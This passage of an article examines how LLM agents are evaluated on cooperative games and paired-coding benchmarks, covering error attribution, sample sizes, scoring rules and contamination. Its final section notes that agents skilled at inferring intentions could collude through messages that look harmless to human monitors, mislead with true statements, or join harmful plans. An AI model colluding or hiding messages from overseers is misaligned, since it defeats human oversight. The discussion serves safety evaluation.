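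Knowing who made each error helps to separate these abilities. For each agent, the organisers report how many games had no errors, how many had an error by that agent, and how many had one by an "opponent". In Codenames, though, the last category seems to include the agent's own teammate. In2AI, the top small model across the three games other than Secret Mafia, won 39 of its 69 Codenames games. It gave an illegal clue in four, and "opponents" did so in 34. If the other team had made all 34 errors, In2AI would have won those games but only five of the 31 without errors.

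The published data list every other player as an opponent, which would explain this odd result. If all spymasters were equally careless, a third of those errors would have come from teammates, and In2AI would have won about 16 of the 31. A test of collaboration should count a partner's errors separately from opponents' errors, because they have the opposite effect on the result.

Reporting results both with and without the games where an agent broke the rules is safer than reporting only error-free games. An agent may break the rules mostly on difficult boards, and removing those games would then make it look better than it is.

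### Playing against a fixed set of agents

A rating also depends on whom the agent has played. During the open stage, some agents raised their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baseline agents that were always available. To give later agents a common standard, the organisers selected a frozen reference set from the small models in the final stage. It has three agents for Codenames, Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma, and four for Secret Mafia.

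A new agent plays 198 games with and against a fixed set of agents, and only the new agent's rating changes. In its 36 Codenames games, it plays equally often in each of the four seats and with each of the three possible teammates. Agents tested in different months therefore get the same partners equally often, and none can raise its rating by choosing weak opponents.

The results are still imprecise. A win rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about 16 percentage points either way over 36 games, and about 33 points over the nine games in each seat. One of the three reference agents gave an illegal clue in 17 of its 69 final-stage games, so errors will continue to affect the results. All three reference agents use models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. If current agents beat them almost every time, the set can't be used to rank those agents.

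### How many games are enough?

In the division without a size limit, the agent with the highest Codenames rating in the final stage had played one game. The next three had played five, four and one. The organisers marked all four as unqualified because they required at least 30 games, but a reader looking only at the ratings would have ranked them at the top.

The same problem is harder to notice when every agent has played ten games. Suppose two models play ten independent games of Hanabi each, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95% interval on the difference between their averages is approximately the observed difference plus or minus

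$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{10}+\frac{3^2}{10}} \approx 2.6$$

Correcting for the small sample widens the interval to 2.8 points either way, so if one model averages 16 and the other 14, the lead could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take about 70 games per model, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point would take about 140.

Giving both models the same shuffled decks, or seeds, can reduce these numbers. Some deals are harder than others, so the researcher compares the two scores on each deal and averages the differences. If $s$ is the standard deviation, $n$ the number of deals and $\rho$ the correlation between the models' scores on the same deal, the margin becomes

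$$1.96\,s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

The margin falls from 2.6 to 1.9 points if the correlation is 0.5, but sharing seeds doesn't help if it is 0. Ramesh and colleagues used the same ten seeds for most models, which makes this analysis possible. However, a seed fixes only the order of the deck, and the models' replies can still vary, so the correlation may be low.

Two models' averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use instead isn't a proper test. Suppose the models average 16 and 13. With the same standard deviation and number of games, their separate intervals run from about 14.1 to 17.9 and from 11.1 to 14.9, which overlap. But the difference is 3 points with a margin of 2.6, or 2.8 with the correction, so it is statistically significant. The mistake is even easier to make with shared seeds, because separate intervals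 ignore the correlation.

Checking what the error bars show is also important. Ramesh and colleagues use standard deviations in their main charts and 95% intervals in a separate set. For ten games with a standard deviation of 3 points, a standard-deviation bar extends 3 points either way and a 95% interval extends about 2.

Comparing many models also produces false positives. Seventeen models make 136 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, testing every pair at a 5% error rate would show about seven differences on average. A researcher can avoid this by choosing a few comparisons beforehand or using a stricter threshold.

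Games are not always independent, because one person may play many of them. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed human-AI Hanabi games, including one set in which two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays. An average over thousands of plays can therefore mostly reflect how two people play. Averaging each person's results before combining them gives everyone equal weight.

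### When a Hanabi team loses its last life

A team that loses its last life either keeps its points, which Fukushima and colleagues call partial scoring, or gets 0, which they call strict scoring. Bard and colleagues note that much of the research before theirs used partial scoring. Ramesh and colleagues later used it too, but *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses strict scoring.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Here are ten invented games by each of two teams:

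| | Bold team | Cautious team |
|---|---|---|
| Games completed | 7, with 19 points each | 10, with 15 points each |
| Games lost on lives | 3, with 14 points on the table | None |
| Average with partial scoring | 17.5 | 15 |
| Average with strict scoring | 13.3 | 15 |

Strict scoring also raises the standard deviation of the bold team's scores from 2.4 to 9.2. A researcher would need about 14 times as many games to measure the team's average score with the same precision.

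Real models differ in this way too. Ramesh and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had lost two lives, then more carefully, but sometimes still lost the third before the deck ran out. Strict scoring would therefore probably help the more careful Grok-3-mini relative to Gemini.

Either rule is acceptable. Partial scoring measures how far a team got, and strict scoring also measures whether it avoided losing all its lives. The agents should know which rule applies, since a team that keeps its points after losing every life has less reason to be careful. The logs should also include the number of lives left, as in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers et al., 2017), so that anyone can calculate both scores from that number and the cards on the table.

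Ramesh and colleagues also report the interquartile mean, which averages roughly the middle half of the scores so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. With ten games, though, it drops about two scores from each end, so a team that fails disastrously in two games can look completely reliable.

### What to compare the score with

A Hanabi score of 12 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Besides the solo baseline, a team that plays at random is useful because it shows how many points can be scored without skill. Agents trained at length on Hanabi show what practice can achieve, so they are a demanding standard for a model that has not practiced the game.

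Scripted agents show how far a few fixed rules can go, and researchers can also use them to check the software. Before their main experiment, Walton-Rivers and colleagues rebuilt two published agents and checked that they got similar results. Fukushima and colleagues ran a similar check on five rule-based agents, and over 100 games each agent's average fell within two standard errors of its published score. In a further 1,000 games, however, one of them averaged 0.3 points below its published score, a gap of about three standard errors, so a short check that would catch a serious bug can still miss a small one.

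Human scores depend on who played. The human comparison for ALEM came from a single game played by three of the game's designers. Fukushima and colleagues took their games between people from hanab.live, a website whose community publishes its own conventions, so those players probably rely on conventions more than casual players do.

A score from games between AI agents may also be a poor guide to how an agent will do with people. Fukushima and colleagues examined this using a measure they call the convention gap. Each time a player plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the play would fail, using only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

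Suppose the red stack is empty, Ben can see no other red cards, and he knows only that one of his own cards is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so playing the card has a 70% chance of failing. If such plays fail only 10% of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points, and his partner's choice of hint must have conveyed more than the colour.

The gap was 26.2 points between people, 16.4 for people playing with AI agents, and −0.6 between rule-based agents. It also depended on the partner. The risks people took, measured by the literal odds, were similar with three AI partners. But their plays failed 34.4% of the time with an agent that chose hints without reasoning about intentions, and 14.4% with one of the two that reasoned about them.

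These tests didn't include LLM agents, but the measure needs only game logs, so researchers could apply it to games that LLM agents have already played. They would need logs from many different deals, since the calculation assumes a random shuffle.

The result would still need careful interpretation, because a player that simply plays every hinted card can have a positive gap if its partner hints only at playable cards. An agent that plays only cards it knows are safe has a gap of 0, whatever its partner tries to convey. Most plays between the rule-based agents were of cards known to be safe.

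### Contamination and repeated tuning

A model may do well because it has seen the test games before. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on Hanabi games from their usual seeds, so they tested it on five other seeds. This guards against memorised deals, but the model and o4-mini then played different deals, so part of the 3-point gap between them could be due to easier or harder decks.

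The researchers have since released more than 1,500 of their games, including the prompts and replies. Models trained after that release may have seen them, so a new test should use new seeds. Running a model on both old and new seeds would show whether it does better on the published deals. A researcher could also check for memorised strategy by renaming the colours or changing a rule slightly and explaining the change in the prompt. A drop in score would suggest memorisation but not prove it, because unfamiliar rules are also harder to follow.

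Researchers can also fit a prompt to the test games without intending to. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good prompts, playing ten different games with each. If game scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best prompt's average will be about 1.8 points too high because it is the luckiest of 20. For a fair test, researchers need to choose the prompt on separate development games, freeze it, and then run the final games once.

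Ramesh and colleagues developed their Sherlock prompt on a five-player deal that was also in the final test. That deal accounted for only one of each model's 40 Sherlock games, so the overlap can't have changed the averages much. The choice of model used to develop the prompt may matter more. They used Grok-3-mini, which then did especially well with the prompt, and a prompt developed with o3 might have produced a different ranking.

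Freezing the agents for the final stage of the *MINDGAMES* competition reduced this problem, but a team could still enter several versions of its agent. Seven of the top ten agents in the Colonel Blotto division without a size limit were versions of In2AI. The best of several similar agents has usually had some luck, so a report should include the number of versions the team tried.

In2AI also shows why a report should distinguish a model from an agent trained for the test. The 8-billion-parameter model, which its team had trained on the competition's games, finished ahead of agents that used GPT-5 with a prompt. This is good evidence that training on these games works, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is generally better at understanding other players.

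### Audit checklist

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wins often, but many games end early | Other players break the rules | Count errors by the agent, its partner and its opponents; report results with and without games containing errors |
| The logs contain no invalid moves | The harness replaces them | Count the original replies that it changed |
| A rating is high after few games or weak opposition | Chance or an easy pool | Require a minimum number of games and use fixed reference agents |
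| One model leads by a point or two | Chance | Calculate an interval on the difference, deal by deal if the models share seeds |
| Many games come from a few people | The results reflect those people | Average by person before averaging across the group |
| The ranking changes with the scoring rule | Some teams lose all their lives | Report both scores and the number of lost games |
| The same model scores differently in two studies | Different harnesses | Run it in both harnesses with the same deals and rules |
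| A high score survives a passive or random partner | The game needs little partner inference | Compare solo play, scripted partners and hidden partner actions |
| An agent does well with copies but badly with people | Shared habits | Report cross-play and games with people separately |
| Inference scores are high but game scores are low | A lenient judge, easy questions or a failure to act on inferences | Have people rate a sample; check actions after correct answers |
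| Scores fall on new deals | Memorised games or chance | Compare old and new seeds over enough games |
| A new prompt's advantage disappears in later tests | Repeated tuning on the test games | Keep the final games separate and report every version tried |

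## What game results show about cooperation elsewhere

A Hanabi score that passes all these checks still measures only how well an agent plays Hanabi. Suppose a company needs coding agents that will share a repository with each other and with people, and one model plays Hanabi much better than another. The company would have a good reason to choose the better player if game scores predicted how well agents do in real work.

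Two other kinds of evidence are easier to get. Researchers can train a model on a game and see whether it improves at other joint tasks. They can also give many models two different tests and see whether the same models do well on both. Neither can replace evidence from real work. Training on Hanabi may help a small model with other joint tasks even if untrained models' Hanabi scores don't predict how well they work with others. Two tests can also agree because more capable models do better at almost everything.

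### Training a small model on Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 examples from games played by o3. Each example included ratings of the possible moves. Qwen produced 16 replies to each prompt, and training made those with highly rated moves more likely.

Its average Hanabi score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 under Sherlock and from about 1.7 to 8.3 under Mycroft.

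The researchers then tried the trained model on other tasks, including a group guessing game. Ten copies of the model each propose a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk, see each other's numbers or find out how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The group wins if it hits the target within 50 rounds.

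| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game, first run of 200 games | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Guessing game, second run of 200 games | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| Questions about events in long texts, shortest texts | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| The same test, longest texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following instructions, average | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Competition mathematics, average | 48.7% | 50.0% |

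The gain in the guessing game averages 11.5 points over the two runs. If the games are independent, the 95% interval is about 5 to 18 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But both runs tested the same trained model, so only repeating the training would show whether the training reliably produces this gain.

The gain may come from better handling of long texts rather than better cooperation. The trained model also did better with long texts, and an agent in the guessing game has to track up to 50 rounds of feedback. A useful control would be a second model trained in the same way on rated moves from a single-player game. If it improved just as much at the guessing game, practice in cooperation would not explain the gain.

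### Does the guessing game need partner inference?

Ramesh and colleagues took their setup from Riedl (2025). *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* explains that the game is hard because identical strategies make the total swing back and forth. If the total is 1 too low and all ten agents add 1, it becomes 9 too high. If they all then subtract 1, it is 1 too low again, so some agents have to behave differently from the rest.

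They can do this by chance, without thinking about each other. Suppose each agent moves its number by 1 in the right direction with probability $p$ and otherwise repeats its last guess. When the total is 1 away from the target, the group wins in the next round if exactly one agent moves:

$$P(\text{win next round}) = 10\,p\,(1-p)^9$$

This is 39% if $p$ is 0.1 and 0% if every agent always moves. Any value of $p$ between 0.05 and 0.2 gives more than 25%, so the agents don't need to know the exact size of the group. They would need to take larger steps at the start to get close to the target, but they still wouldn't need theory of mind.

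People seem to use similar restraint. *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) found that human groups improved with practice and reacted less strongly to feedback as the rounds went on. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared those groups with four language models from 2024 and 2025. In a version where players learned the exact error, human groups corrected about 77% of it on average, while the models overshot and corrected 139%. In groups of 10 to 17, 19% of people kept the same number for an entire game, which no language model ever did. Their fixed choices left fewer players to coordinate.

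Maini and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repeat its guess more often. To earn the reward, the model had to give a coherent reason that took the group into account, but it didn't have to predict anyone's next number. Versions that repeated their guess some of the time often solved more games than versions that almost always or almost never did, so steadier behaviour can evidently raise the score by itself.

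Riedl tested reasoning about partners more directly, with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each condition. Giving the agents personas and telling them to think about what others might do led them to take on more distinct roles but didn't significantly change how often they won. Some agents built on Qwen3, a reasoning model, got stuck in endless loops as they tried to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback.

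The Hanabi-trained model may therefore have won more games because it changed its guesses less often. Researchers could check this by counting repeated guesses before and after training, and by adding the chance rule as a scripted baseline.

### Training on other cooperative tasks

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, provide stronger evidence that communication skills transfer. In their training task, each agent sees part of a table of ratings, and the team has to find the option with the highest total. The task is simple enough for a program to calculate the probability that the best option $y^*$ is best, given everything agent $i$ has seen and heard, $K_i$. The researchers add up how surprising the right answer would be to each agent:

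$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

The reward for a message depends on how much it reduces $\Phi$. A message that raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners earns two bits. Repeating something everyone knows earns nothing, and inventing a rating brings a penalty.

After training, three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters all improved on seven collaboration tasks they had not practised. They also achieved a higher combined score than models trained on the same table task but rewarded only for the team's final result, which suggests that rewarding useful messages made a difference. However, some of the seven tasks, like the training task, divide information among agents, so they resemble it more than ordinary work does.

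A willingness to cooperate can transfer to new settings. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), a model trained on one cooperation game succeeded in 91.5% of trades in a different simulated world, despite a prompt to exploit others, compared with 21.6% for the untrained model. This doesn't show that the trained model became better at reading its partners.

*CollabBench* used all five of its Overcooked scenarios for training, so an improvement there doesn't show that the agent would do better in a new kitchen. In the household game, the researchers set aside 10 of the 50 scenarios for testing.

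### Agreement between tests

How well a model works as a partner is only partly consistent across the games covered so far. GPT-4-turbo did much better relative to trained agents in Overcooked than in Hanabi, while Grok-3-mini was a useful partner in both Hanabi and the mazes.

Even a strong correlation between two tests can be misleading. Let $H$ be a model's Hanabi score, $C$ its score when coding with a partner and $S$ its score when coding alone. The partial correlation measures how closely $H$ and $C$ agree after allowing for $S$:

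$$r_{HC \cdot S} = \frac{r_{HC} - r_{HS}\,r_{CS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HS}^2)(1-r_{CS}^2)}}$$

If scores in Hanabi and paired coding correlate at 0.7, and each correlates at 0.8 with solo coding scores, the partial correlation between Hanabi and paired coding, controlling for solo coding, is 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17. The Hanabi score would then add little to what a company could learn about paired coding from a solo coding test.

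### Coding in pairs

Coding is one of the easier kinds of joint work to study outside games, because researchers can run the finished program to see whether it works. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start with separate copies of the same code, and each has to add a different feature. They can't see each other's edits, but they can send messages at any time. The researchers then merge the changes and run the tests for both features. The features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks their reference solutions conflict, so the agents have good reason to coordinate.

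Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts for most models but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, a pair divided the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values to use.

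Newer results depend on how the agents are organised. CooperBench (2026), the project's rerun with GPT-5.5, reports that one agent succeeded 56% of the time and two agents sharing a version-control system succeeded 51% of the time. Teams with a shared task list, a scratchpad and a lead agent that combined the work reached 61%. Since the rerun also changed how agents shared their code, the smaller gap between one agent and two can't be attributed to the newer model alone.

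*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents adopt rules for working together, which a program then enforced. When all agents used the same model, these pairs completed 28 of 47 tasks and a single agent completed 26. That difference is too small to show an advantage, but ordinary pairs did worse than the single agent. *Relic* also excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 task pairs as broken, so the earlier success rates may be too low.

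Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, study two developers who each give an agent a request without knowing about the other. In a simplified example, one wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other wants an option to sort it in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line. Each version works alone, but neither does both jobs. Here are Claude Opus 4.8's success rates for conflicting requests like these, and for requests that need a shared interface:

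| Setup | Conflicting requests | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents who know about each other but can't send messages | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, with the partner's request included in the prompt | 56% | 83% |
| One agent works after the other | 54% | 77% |

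The unaware agents had no reason to look for a partner, so their result reflects the harm from working separately rather than a failure to read intentions. The results with messages are more informative. Success was far higher when each agent was given its partner's request than when the agents had to discover and use it themselves, though part of this gain may have come from one agent doing both jobs. The best messaging system tested reached 32% on conflicting requests and 77% on those with a shared interface.

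### Do coding agents fail as game agents do?

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, an agent said what it was doing and its partner acted as though it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't keep a promise, and in 26%, communication broke down, for example because an agent didn't answer a question.

In the most common failure, the agent had the information it needed about its partner but didn't act on it, which resembles the belief-action gap in Overcooked. The broken promises resemble the results in ALEM, where agents seldom wrote down what a teammate had agreed to do.

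Mediratta and colleagues found a failure that looks more like misreading an intention. When agents took turns, they overwrote their partner's work in 15% of handovers if they saw only the current code, and in 30% if they also saw the history of edits. In the transcripts, agents often seemed to mistake those edits for failed attempts at their own task. A Hanabi player makes a similar mistake when they see a hint but misunderstand the reason for it.

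Larger teams also tend to do worse in both games and other tests. In a small, 46-task *CooperBench* experiment, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of joint planning in simulated environments, success fell from 48.8% to 43.1%. Poor teamwork may not be the only cause, because larger teams may also have more features or subtasks to complete.

Agents in ALEM coordinated much worse without messages, but pairs in *CooperBench* did about as well without them as with them. One reason may be that ALEM's agents can see where their teammates are, while a coding agent in *CooperBench* can't check what its partner claims to have changed in another copy of the code.

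Similar failures make it plausible that games and coding require some of the same abilities, but they don't show that a model that fails less often in a game will also fail less often at coding. *CooperBench* is itself a test, with prepared tasks and no human colleagues. To find out whether game scores predict how well agents work in real teams, researchers would need to record several models' scores, follow agents using those models in ordinary teams, and count how often colleagues had to correct or redo the agents' work.

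### Cooperative skill and safety

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate ways for groups of AI agents to fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, like two cooks who both fetch plates. In conflict, agents have different goals and end up with a worse result than they could have reached together, as when both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that harm others. For example, agents that set prices for competing shops might all keep prices high, or an agent that reviews code might approve another agent's faulty work.

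A high score in Hanabi or Overcooked is evidence only about miscoordination, because players can't gain by betraying a partner and there is no outsider to harm. Agents that are better at inferring a partner's intentions should miscoordinate less. The same skill could reduce or increase conflict, since an agent that understands its partner can use that understanding to find a better deal or to exploit the partner.

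Agents that are better at inferring a partner's intentions could also collude more easily. They could exchange messages that look harmless to a human monitor but, like Hanabi hints, convey more than their literal meaning.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to model other people's beliefs could also help with manipulation. They respond that their work concerns cooperative settings, but this doesn't limit what somebody does with a trained model later. An agent that can predict what a listener will conclude from a true statement can also choose true statements that mislead.

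An agent that always cooperates isn't necessarily safe. The trained agents in *You Only Align Once* kept trading even when their prompt told them to exploit others. That behavior is usually desirable, but an agent that is equally willing to help every partner might join in a harmful plan. A safety test should therefore include partners that the agent ought to refuse, and score those refusals separately from how well it helps.

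### Should developers train agents on these games?

Games offer plenty of practice with automatic scoring, and mistakes in them don't damage anyone's work. The experiments with small models also suggest that some of what agents learn in games is useful elsewhere. In *CooperBench*, successful pairs sometimes divided the roles clearly, claimed exact ranges of lines or negotiated a plan before starting. Such coordination was rare, but Khatua and colleagues suggest that training could make it more common. Chen and colleagues penalized agents for inventing ratings, which shows that such training can discourage false information as well as reward useful messages.

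The main argument against training agents on cooperative games is that nobody can yet be sure what they learn. They may get better at reading partners, or only become more consistent and better at keeping track of the game. Agents that train with copies of themselves may also develop private conventions that fail with people. Training on Hanabi makes it less useful as a test, because a high score no longer shows how the model handles a game it hasn't practised. If training does make agents better at reading partners, they can also use that ability to deceive.

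Better organisation may also solve some problems with fewer resources than training. Having one agent work after the other raised success on conflicting requests from 16% to 54% with about the same amount of computation and no training. Mediratta and colleagues object that hundreds of agents can't wait for each other in this way, so the case for training is stronger in large teams than in pairs. Developers who train agents on cooperative games should compare them before and after training in games where deception or collusion pays off, because a higher cooperative score alone would not show whether either had increased.
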